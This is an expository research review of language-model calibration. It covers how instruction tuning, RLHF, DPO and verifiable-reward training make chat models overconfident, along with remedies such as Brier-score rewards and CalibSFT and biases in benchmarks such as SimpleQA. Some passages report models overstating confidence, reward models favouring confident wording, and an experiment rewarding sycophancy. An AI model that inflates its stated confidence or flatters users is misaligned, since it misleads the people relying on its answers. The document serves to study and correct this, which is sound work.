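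*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares base and tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, but on a different quantity, entropy calibration, which is how closely a model's uncertainty over the text it generates matches its log loss on human text. Tuning seemed to reduce the calibration error in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 and increase it in Llama 3. According to the paper, Llama 3's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, may have been misconfigured, so even this contrast between two Llama generations is doubtful.

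Other studies test chat models without their base versions. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 chat models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3, on five multiple-choice question sets. Most were clearly overconfident in their token probabilities, and more accurate models were not significantly better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21). However, 14 models are too few to reliably detect a moderate relationship.

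Discrimination improved with accuracy (correlation 0.83). AUROC rose from 0.57 for Llama 2 7B to 0.71 for Llama 3 8B, and from 0.69 to 0.82 between the two 70B models. Most of this gain probably reflects higher accuracy rather than a change in how Meta tuned the models. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B were almost equally accurate (58.3% and 58.6%) and had similar AUROC values (0.69 and 0.71). The newer chat models' token probabilities therefore separated right answers from wrong ones better, but there is no clear sign that they were closer to the true success rates.

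Expected calibration error (ECE) can fall because a model is right more often, even if it is no less confident. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) tests Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B on LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly refreshed questions. On one measure of confidence, ECE fell from 0.74 for the older model to 0.55 for the newer one with its reasoning mode off, while accuracy rose from 17.0% to 38.5%. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, their mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which is about 91% for Qwen2.5 and 94% for Qwen3. On that assumption, ECE fell only because the newer model answered more questions correctly.

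The trend could be tested properly with existing models. Nakkiran and colleagues ran base and tuned versions of Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 through the same procedure, but did not compare the size of the penalty from tuning between one release and the next.

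## Training experiments on what makes chat models overconfident

A released chat model has been through many training steps, so comparing it with its base version cannot show which step made it overconfident. Researchers can separate the steps by tuning a model themselves, but two early experiments disagree about the effect of RLHF. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that supervised tuning on instructions harmed calibration and that RLHF did little further harm. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that RLHF made models more overconfident, and that the reward models used in RLHF give higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, whether the answers are good or bad.

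### Instruction tuning and RLHF

Zhu and colleagues started from LLaMA 7B, a base model that Meta released in 2023. They tuned it on two sets of instructions with answers: Alpaca, which a GPT model generated from 175 seed tasks, and OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. They cut the sets to the same size for a fair comparison and trained for three passes through the data. They then measured token-probability confidence when the model predicted the next token of ordinary text, predicted the first token of names in Wikipedia articles, and answered MMLU questions.

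Tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration the most, and in almost every run the ECE grew as training went on. OpenAssistant did less harm. After one epoch on it, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, but its calibration got worse in later epochs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca is more harmful because its answers are more similar to each other.

The harm also depended on how much of the model was trained. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, and with this method extra epochs often raised ECE by only about 0.001.

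For the RLHF stage, Zhu and colleagues trained the Alpaca-tuned model further with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose. The reward model was trained on GPT-4's rankings of answers rather than human ones. After three epochs, ECE was not noticeably worse than before RLHF.

Leng and colleagues studied stated confidence instead, asking models to answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. In two pairs of released models, they compared the versions from before and after preference training. The first pair, based on Llama 3 8B, used PPO, and the second, Tulu 2 7B, used DPO. The models used a broad range of ratings before this training but mostly gave ratings near the top of the scale afterwards. The team also ran PPO on versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B that had only had supervised tuning. Across six question sets, accuracy generally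 rose, but so did ECE, and the confidence ratings became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

To find the cause of the overconfidence, the researchers tested reward models on pairs of a better and a worse answer. They attached a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When comparing two copies of the same answer that differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even if the answer was the worse of the original pair. When the worse answer had a high score and the better answer had a low one, the reward models chose the worse answer far more often than they did without scores.

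This bias cannot be the whole explanation, because none of the training prompts in the ordinary PPO runs asked for a confidence score, so the reward model had no scores to reward. It may be part of a wider bias towards confident wording, which would affect every answer.

The two experiments measured different things, which could explain part of the disagreement. A reward model that scores confident wording higher directly affects the confidence a model states in its answers, but only indirectly affects the probability it assigns to an answer letter. But preference training can also make other measures of confidence less reliable, as happened with answer frequency when Nakkiran and colleagues tested a DPO-tuned Mistral 7B model.

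Two features of Zhu and colleagues' design probably matter more. They ran RLHF with LoRA, which their own results show limits damage to calibration, and they started from the model whose calibration instruction tuning had harmed most. Their result therefore shows that RLHF with LoRA adds little error to an already badly calibrated model, but not what full RLHF would do to a well-calibrated one.

### Preference collapse

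In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues propose an explanation for the damage to token probabilities. If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a model that matched their preferences would put 70% of its probability on A and 30% on B. Models tuned on preferences tend to put nearly all of it on A, which the paper calls preference collapse. Xiao and colleagues argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not it is correct.

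The formula for DPO shows how this can happen even with perfect data. Let *q* be the share of people who prefer A, and let Δ be the logarithm of the factor by which tuning changes the model's odds of A over B. The expected loss is

$$-q\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta) - (1-q)\ln\sigma(-\beta\Delta),$$

where σ is the logistic function and β is a setting that limits how far tuning moves the model. The loss is lowest when σ(βΔ) = *q*, which means that tuning multiplies the odds by

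$$e^{\Delta} = \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With *q* = 0.7 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 4,800. A model that started with 50% on A would end with 99.98%. If each pair of answers has only one vote, *q* is 1 for that pair, and the loss keeps falling as the odds grow without limit. DPO's log loss applies to which answer people prefer, not to the model's own probability for an answer, so it lacks the calibrating effect of next-token training.

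Xiao and colleagues tested four open models, tuned by RLHF or DPO, on a mix of general and medical multiple-choice questions and found ECE between 0.14 and 0.20. The team deliberately chose badly calibrated models, so these figures do not show what is typical. They left out Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration looked decent in their tests.

To repair the models' calibration, the team gave each one further supervised training on 3,000 questions with correct answers. This cut ECE to 0.02–0.07 and raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points. On a science test not used in the training, ECE fell from 0.09–0.13 to 0.02–0.07.

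### Likelihood and reward

Supervised training repaired calibration in these models, although Zhu and colleagues had found that it made calibration worse. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, give a general account that helps explain the improvement. Supervised training is maximum-likelihood training, which pulls the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training data. Reinforcement learning instead raises the probability of outputs that score above average, and repeated updates can turn even a slight advantage into near-certainty.

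On this account, supervised training improves calibration only if its data resemble the test questions. Xiao and colleagues trained on questions much like their test questions, whereas Zhu and colleagues trained on a small set of general instructions. Three passes through such a set can make a model confident in answers written in that style without making its confidence match its accuracy on anything else.

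Xie and colleagues tested their account on Qwen3 4B, a released chat model that had already been through reinforcement learning. They trained it further in three ways on the same data, covering seven benchmarks. One was GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen label or, for open questions, to "Yes" when it judged its own answer.

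| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The supervised result fits the account well. The GRPO and DPO results fit less well, because ECE fell under both, although according to the abstract they make confidence less reliable. Xie and colleagues attribute the fall to higher accuracy, but that cannot be the full reason. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, GRPO lowered ECE from 0.255 to 0.191 while accuracy barely changed (54.2% before and 54.4% after). The training data included tasks in which the model judged its own answers, so this GRPO run may have rewarded it for recognising its mistakes, which ordinary training does not do.

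In a practical test, the team let the models look up documents whenever their confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that the original model looked up only from 25% to 31%, because most of its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After supervised training, the same change in threshold increased the share from 2% to 84%, which would give users much more control over how cautious the system is.

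### Right-or-wrong grading

Reward training could in principle teach a model to admit doubt, but only if the reward depends on whether the model expresses doubt. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right about a question and can reply in three ways. The table gives the expected reward for each reply under two reward rules.

| Reply | 1 if right, 0 otherwise | 1 if right, −1 if wrong, 0 for "I don't know" |
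|---|---|---|
| A firm answer | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| The same answer with "I'm about 30% sure" | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

Under the first rule, the model gains nothing by including the warning and loses 0.3 by answering "I don't know". It would probably earn more by claiming 90% confidence than by admitting to 30% if the reward model favoured high confidence scores, as those tested by Leng and colleagues did.

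Kalai and colleagues found that the vast majority of popular benchmarks use the first rule, and they prove that abstaining is never the best reply under it, whatever the model believes about the answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam among these benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but a model's confidence does not affect its accuracy score. These benchmarks affect a model only if developers train it to score well on them or use similar rewards, so the argument identifies an incentive but does not measure its effect.

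Kalai and colleagues recommend penalising errors and telling the model how large the penalty is. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − λ(1 − *p*) if it answers, so it should answer only if *p* is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 75% for a penalty of three points. As the last column of the table shows, this scoring makes "I don't know" the best reply when the model has a 30% chance of being right, but it doesn't reward the model for stating an accurate percentage.

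It can also fail as a training method. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) reports that a model trained on such a reward can gradually stop answering instead of learning the right threshold for abstaining. Once it abstains almost every time, it rarely tries an answer that could earn a reward, so it gets little training signal to start answering again.

Sycophancy may also contribute to overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest that RLHF harms calibration partly by teaching models to adjust their confidence to the user's beliefs. Experimental support for this is weak so far. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded Qwen3 8B for sycophancy over two epochs of GRPO. ECE rose by only 0.006, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.38).

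### Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards

Newer models also learn from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the answer key or a program passes its tests. This method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), doesn't use a reward model, so it avoids any bias that model might have towards confident wording. But the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so models still have an incentive to guess.

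Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3 8B on mathematical problems with its reasoning mode off. Over about 120 steps of GRPO, mean token-probability confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Positive calibration error, a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on average across five mathematical tests.

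Ordinary ECE fell over the same training, from 0.311 to 0.248. Under the paper's formula, positive calibration error is part of ECE and could never be larger, yet the reported value is larger, so the team presumably averaged over the overconfident bins alone. If so, answers in those bins became more overconfident while the error over all answers shrank. The confidence of 0.98 cannot describe the same answers as the ECE, because it would imply an ECE of at least 0.37 at the reported 60% accuracy.

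A second experiment shows the pattern more clearly. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) also trained Qwen3 8B on mathematical problems with a right-or-wrong reward. They tested the model's stated confidence on eight mathematical test sets and eight others, mostly of factual questions. The table gives both teams' results before and after RLVR.

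| Test | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | Token probability | 49.0% to 60.4% | 0.311 to 0.248 | 0.796 to 0.749 |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | Stated | 46.4% to 57.4% | 0.435 to 0.372 | 0.609 to 0.532 |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | Stated | 59.3% to 64.2% | 0.344 to 0.315 | 0.719 to 0.732 |
| Wang and colleagues, other subjects | Stated | 45.4% to 43.9% | 0.469 to 0.515 | 0.657 to 0.642 |

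Assuming the models were overconfident at every confidence level, their mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, and it rose by 2 to 5 percentage points in all four rows. In mathematics, accuracy rose by more than confidence did, so ECE fell. In other subjects, accuracy fell and ECE rose, which a calibration test using only mathematics would have missed. RLVR on mathematics seems to have raised the model's confidence across subjects, including on questions it had not become better at answering.

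Ma and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a right-or-wrong reward causes overconfidence, because the reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on correct solutions. This certainty is harmless on training questions that the model now always gets right, but it persists when a question changes slightly and its answer is now wrong. Their claim that the best policy must put all its probability on a single solution is too strong, since a model that spreads its probability over several correct solutions earns the same reward. Putting all the probability on correct solutions is still enough to explain near-certainty about the final answer.

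Both experiments started with a released chat model and briefly trained it further in one way. Unlike the comparisons of open models on MMLU, they do not measure how much worse calibrated a chat model is than its base model. Released reasoning models go through longer and more varied training, so they may not follow the same pattern.

### Rewards that include confidence

Several experiments have reduced overconfidence by changing the reward. Leng and colleagues tried two ways of correcting the bias in reward models. One was to train the reward model further on answers with random confidence scores, so that it gave higher rewards for high confidence on answers people had chosen and for low confidence on answers they had rejected.

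The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during PPO. Let *r* be the score for the answer without its stated confidence, *r̄* a running average of past scores, and *s* the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The adjusted reward is

$$r + 2\,(r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5).$$

Suppose the average is 1.0. An answer that scores 0.8 earns 0.64 if the model states 90% confidence and 0.96 if it states 10%. An answer that scores 1.2 earns 1.36 at 90% and 1.04 at 10%.

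Both methods gave lower ECE than ordinary PPO on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with similar or higher accuracy. On school mathematics, the first method lowered the ECE of Llama 3 8B by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7. Neither method needs an answer key, so both can be used for ordinary conversation, but they tie confidence to what people prefer rather than to what is true. A further weakness of the second method is that its reward is linear in *s*, so the reward is always highest at 0% or 100% and never at an intermediate value such as 70%.

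Damani, Puri and colleagues proposed a reward without this weakness in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model gives an answer and a confidence *c*. With *z* equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2.$$

The first term rewards a right answer, and the second subtracts the Brier score. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

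$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero when *c* equals *p* and lowers the reward for any other *c*, so the model earns the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. With *p* = 0.6, the model earns 0.36 on average if it states 60% and 0.24 if it states 95%. The reward also gives the model no incentive to choose worse answers, because at *c* = *p* the expected reward is *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

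The reward for correctness is essential. Without it, a model that reports its true probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of −*p*(1 − *p*), which is zero whether the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong, so the model could get a perfect score by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) identifies a similar problem in rewards based on answer frequency, where calibration training alone can leave accuracy stagnant or falling. In an extreme case, Xiao and colleagues trained a model only to reduce ECE, and it ended up guessing at random among four options, with almost no calibration error and 25% accuracy.

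Replacing the Brier term in the reward with a log score, ln *c* for a right answer and ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, would undermine the incentive to be right at this weight, even though a log score is strictly proper. A model that has a 50% chance of being right and reports 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It could earn zero by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence.

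Ma et al. and Wang et al. both repeated the Brier-reward training on Qwen3 8B. Across five mathematics tests, Ma et al. found an ECE of 0.139, compared with 0.372 for stated confidence after ordinary RLVR, and AUROC rose from 0.532 to 0.753. However, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for ordinary RLVR.

They attribute this loss of accuracy to a conflict between training for correctness and training for calibration. In an overconfident model whose more confident answers are more often right, training for correctness also raises average confidence, while training for calibration pushes it down. To avoid this conflict, they have the model write its confidence after its answer, and they reward the answer's tokens only for correctness and the confidence tokens only for calibration. This method reached an ECE of 0.128 and 60.8% accuracy, compared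 with 56.5% accuracy for the Brier reward.

The Brier reward may reduce accuracy less than it seems to. Ordinary RLVR scored 60.4% over the five tests when the model only had to answer, but 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence, so most of its lead over the Brier reward came from not having to state confidence. Wang and colleagues found no loss of accuracy in their mathematical tests, where models scored 65.3% with the Brier reward, 64.7% with separate rewards and 64.2% with ordinary RLVR.

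### CalibSFT

The Brier reward works less well outside mathematics, where Wang and colleagues still measured an ECE of 0.312. They attribute this to the confidence values the model gives before reinforcement learning starts. Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B all gave confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, including the wrong ones. Reinforcement learning adjusts each confidence value in proportion to how often the model gives it, so a model that almost never gives 30% confidence has little chance to learn when 30% would be right. After training with the Brier reward, accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on a hard mathematical test than on an easier one, but mean confidence was only about 10 points lower.

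Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised tuning before reinforcement learning. The team draws 50 answers to each question and gives each answer a confidence target halfway between the success rate on that question and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the success rate is 0.6, so each right answer gets a target of 0.8 and each wrong one a target of 0.3. The mean target is still 0.6, so average confidence on the question matches the success rate even though right answers get higher targets than wrong ones.

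Two further steps prevent side effects. The target is exactly 0 or 1 for 61% of the answers, so the team samples equally from all target values to give the model practice with the whole scale. It also trains the model to state the target confidence on every answer but to imitate the reasoning only when the answer is correct, so that the model learns to doubt its mistakes and not to repeat them.

| Training of Qwen3 8B | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
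|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | 64.2% | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.515 |
| Brier reward | 65.3% | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.255 |
| CalibSFT, then Brier reward | 67.2% | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.182 |

Combining CalibSFT with the Brier reward gave the lowest ECE in both groups. CalibSFT alone produced much of the reduction, but in other subjects it lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612, so it corrected the average level of confidence but made confidence a poorer guide to which answers were wrong. Adding the Brier reward raised AUROC to 0.713. ECE improved similarly with four other confidence rewards, and with the Brier reward on Gemma 4 E2B, where mean ECE over six tests fell from 0.234 to 0.125.

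Reinforcement learning therefore does not inevitably make models overconfident, though an ECE of 0.182 on unfamiliar subjects is still large. The experiments with these remedies used open models with at most 8 billion parameters, and they do not show whether any developer has used one of the remedies in a released flagship model. The nine recent model reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed do not show this either, because none includes calibration results.

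## Stated confidence on short factual questions, from GPT-3.5 onwards

Since 2023, researchers have asked chat models to state their confidence in their answers, often on short factual questions, which are easy to mark. Nearly all these tests leave out base models, so they cannot measure how much chat tuning worsens calibration. Newer and larger models usually have lower calibration error, mostly because they get more answers right. Their average stated confidence has changed much less than their accuracy.

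### The first tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*Just Ask for Calibration* tested five models, all tuned with human feedback, on 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. The team could not read token probabilities from the closed models, so they asked each question ten times and used answer frequency instead. They compared these frequencies with the probability a model stated alongside a single guess. In another version, the model gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the team counted only the guess given the highest probability. The table gives the mean ECE over the three question sets.

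| Model | Answer frequency | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.282 | 0.230 | 0.107 |
| GPT-4 | 0.247 | 0.192 | 0.098 |
| Claude 1 | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.199 |
| Claude 2 | 0.226 | 0.207 | 0.131 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.274 | 0.218 | 0.135 |

With one guess, stated confidence was better calibrated than answer frequency in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. The other three all involved Claude models. This is the main evidence that stated confidence can be better calibrated than other measures after chat tuning. The team also compared Llama 2 70B's token probabilities before and after tuning and found that RLHF generally made them worse calibrated, as OpenAI had found for GPT-4.

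Expected calibration error (ECE) was lower for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5, and lower for Claude 2 than for Claude 1. But the wording of the prompt affected ECE more than the model generation did. With one guess per question, ECE was 0.04 lower for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5, while asking GPT-3.5 for four guesses instead of one lowered its ECE by 0.12. On the science questions, GPT-3.5's ECE rose from 0.234 to 0.340 when the researchers asked for the probability in a separate message after the answer. Comparing two studies that used different prompts therefore cannot show whether a later model is less overconfident.

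The choice of questions affected calibration even more. With one guess, ECE was between 0.02 and 0.08 on TriviaQA for every model, but between 0.34 and 0.44 on TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on the other two sets, so their stated confidence responded somewhat to difficulty, but it didn't fall nearly enough to match their accuracy.

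### Confidence near the top of the scale

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested models' stated confidence on eight sets of questions, mostly on reasoning, with some on law and business ethics. The models mostly gave values between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating how people talk about confidence. The reward models that favour high confidence scores, described in the previous section, could be another cause.

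Mean expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.520 for GPT-3, 0.461 for Vicuna 13B, 0.436 for Llama 2 70B, 0.377 for GPT-3.5 and 0.180 for GPT-4. Discrimination between right and wrong answers improved much less. GPT-4's mean AUROC was only 0.627, where 0.5 is chance, so its stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

ECE can fall without a model getting any better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. On school mathematics, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.310 when it answered directly and 0.064 when Xiong and colleagues asked it to reason step by step. With step-by-step reasoning, it was right 93.6% of the time and gave 100% confidence on every question, so its ECE equalled its error rate.

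Xiong and colleagues also found that answer frequency worked better than stated confidence, which seems to contradict *Just Ask for Calibration*. For GPT-3.5, using agreement among five answers instead of one stated percentage lowered mean ECE from 0.250 to 0.187 and, on school mathematics, raised AUROC from 0.548 to 0.927. The findings probably differ because the models' mistakes were of different kinds. Arithmetic errors tend to produce a different wrong answer each time, so disagreement among answers is a useful warning. A model that has learned a popular misconception will repeat it, so answer frequency will indicate high confidence in a wrong answer. On TruthfulQA, the ECE of answer frequency was above 0.40 for all five models.

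### SimpleQA

By 2024, TriviaQA had become too easy to separate the best models. OpenAI replaced it with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Two people answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept it only if they agreed. From a further check of 1,000 questions, the team estimates that about 3% of items have a faulty question or reference answer, which is too few to explain much overconfidence.

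Wei and colleagues measured stated confidence by asking GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, for a best guess and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. They sorted the answers into 15 equal-width bins and plotted accuracy against stated confidence. Humanity's Last Exam later used the same approach to request confidence scores on harder questions.

Accuracy rose with stated confidence for all four models but was well below it. OpenAI describes the size of the gap only in words. GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o mini, and o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini. The two larger models also answered far more questions correctly in the ordinary SimpleQA test (38.2% for GPT-4o and 42.7% for o1-preview, compared with 8.6% for GPT-4o mini and 8.1% for o1-mini), so they would have been better calibrated even if all four had stated similar confidence.

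The models appeared better calibrated when confidence was measured by answer frequency. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times at a temperature of 1 and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. The two were roughly equal for o1-preview, the best calibrated of the four on this measure, although it was overconfident when it stated a percentage. The method may make the models look slightly less overconfident than they are, because it groups answers by exact wording, so variations in wording lower the measured confidence.

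### Questions chosen because GPT-4 got them wrong

SimpleQA's questions are not a random sample of factual questions. The contractors who wrote them for OpenAI saw four answers from OpenAI models to each question and could keep it only if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the process, all four answers came from versions of GPT-4. Later the team replaced one of those versions with GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes the rule differently, saying that most questions had to get a false answer from GPT-4o or GPT-3.5.

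Selecting questions that a model got wrong makes that model look more overconfident than it is. Suppose two models state 80% confidence on all 100 questions in a set and each gets 80 right, so both are perfectly calibrated. A test designer then keeps only the 20 questions the older model got wrong. The newer model makes different mistakes and gets 10 of the 20 right, while the older model gets none, though both still state 80% confidence.

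| Model | Confidence | Accuracy, all 100 | Accuracy, 20 kept | Overconfidence gap, 20 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 80% | 80% | 0% | 0.80 |
| Newer | 80% | 80% | 50% | 0.30 |

The newer model appears much less overconfident on the kept questions, although the two models are equally well calibrated on the full set. It still shows some overconfidence on the kept questions because some are hard for both models. SimpleQA's rule was less severe, since one wrong answer in four was enough to keep a question, but it also exaggerates the overconfidence of the GPT-4 generation and makes later models look better by comparison.

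Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's models to see whether the questions were hard only for OpenAI's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got just 28.9% right, which suggests that some of the difficulty is not specific to OpenAI's models. It declined to answer 35% of the questions and was right on 44.5% of those it attempted, compared with 38.0% for GPT-4o. Claude's higher accuracy on attempted questions could be because the questions were chosen partly for being hard for GPT-4o, or because Claude declined the ones it was least sure of.

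*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the benchmark cut to 1,000 questions, gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Haas and colleagues removed near-duplicates, such as most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and corrected faulty answers. These corrections made the test easier, so they made it harder again by favouring questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong and dropping those that all three got right.

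GPT-4o's score fell by 3.5 points from the old set to the new one, while GPT-5's rose by 1.8, so GPT-5's lead grew from 12.1 to 17.4 points with no change in either model. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, both close relatives of one of the selecting models, lost 4.0 and 4.4 points. The corrections may account for some of these shifts, but selection would produce this pattern. If both GPT models' stated confidence stayed the same across the two sets, a study using the new set would find that overconfidence fell by roughly five points more from GPT-4o to GPT-5 than a study using the old set would.

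Benchmark developers can shift this selection bias to different models but cannot easily remove it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes 2,104 factual questions chosen because they were difficult for a group of open-source models. This choice should distort comparisons between successive closed models less, but it puts the open models used for selection at a disadvantage.

### The same models on hard and easier questions

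Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, provides the numbers that OpenAI's plots lack. He asked nine chat models for an answer and a confidence score on SimpleQA, 2,922 easier questions from FaVIQ, and 1,000 from TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.450 and GPT-4o mini had one of 0.750.

Chhikara does not give the models' mean confidence, so the table again uses accuracy plus ECE as an estimate, which should work well on questions this hard. The models are in rough order of release.

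| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | Estimated confidence | FaVIQ accuracy | FaVIQ ECE | Estimated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20.4% | 0.612 | 82% | 54.8% | 0.357 | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 0.810 | 86% | 30.9% | 0.587 | 90% |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.7% | 0.760 | 89% | 45.0% | 0.463 | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 0.450 | 80% | 56.2% | 0.315 | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.5% | 0.799 | 85% | 35.8% | 0.581 | 94% |
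| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 0.750 | 83% | 47.2% | 0.426 | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% | 0.799 | 85% | 36.3% | 0.532 | 89% |
| QwQ 32B | 7.6% | 0.680 | 76% | 38.3% | 0.530 | 91% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.7% | 0.631 | 70% | 39.1% | 0.499 | 89% |

On SimpleQA, GPT-4o was 27 points more accurate than GPT-4o mini but only about 3 points less confident, so nearly all of its advantage in ECE came from answering more questions correctly. Llama 3 70B had a lower ECE than Llama 3 8B even though it was slightly more confident. These estimates seem to contradict Chhikara's conclusion that scale mainly improves a model's ability to judge its own certainty.

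QwQ 32B and Llama 4 Scout, both from 2025 and shown in the last two rows, seem to have adjusted their confidence more to the difficulty of the questions. Their confidence was 16 and 19 points lower, respectively, on SimpleQA than on FaVIQ. Among the seven older models, confidence was only 3 to 9 points lower, although accuracy was 21 to 39 points lower. Llama 4 Scout comes from the same developer as the three Llama 3 models and was about as accurate on SimpleQA as the two small ones, so higher accuracy cannot explain its lower ECE.

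This is weak evidence of a trend because it rests on two models and on estimates. The estimates would rise by up to about four points if Chhikara left unanswered questions out of the ECE, though the pattern would stay the same. His prompt contained six sample answers with confidence scores from 25 to 91, which may have influenced the models, whereas OpenAI's contained none. A model that gives 70% confidence while getting 7% of its answers right is still extremely overconfident.

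Chhikara also compares tuning methods, but his comparison does not isolate their effects. He classifies QwQ 32B as tuned without RLHF and notes that it was better calibrated than the small Llama models, which were tuned with RLHF. But QwQ has four times as many parameters and a different developer. It is also a reasoning model, and developers usually train those with some form of reinforcement learning.

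### Adding wrong options

In a second experiment, Chhikara showed the models the correct answer and three plausible wrong ones written by GPT-4o mini. Psychologists have found that considering alternatives makes people less overconfident, and he wanted to know whether the same was true of language models. Expected calibration error (ECE) on SimpleQA fell from 0.450 to 0.037 for GPT-4o and from 0.750 to 0.320 for GPT-4o mini.

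Most of this improvement occurred because the options made the questions easier. A model that sees four options can get 25% right by guessing, and it may recognise a name that it could not recall. GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 8.5% to 47.4%. The models stayed nearly as confident as before, or became more so. Adding accuracy and ECE again gives a mean confidence that fell from about 83% to 79% for GPT-4o mini and rose from about 70% to 79% for Llama 4 Scout.

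The four-guess prompt in *Just Ask for Calibration* is a better test of the psychological idea, because the model has to generate the alternatives itself and gets no help with the answer. The prompt cut GPT-3.5's ECE on science questions from 0.234 to 0.065 but barely changed the separation between right and wrong answers, so the model probably did become less confident in this case.

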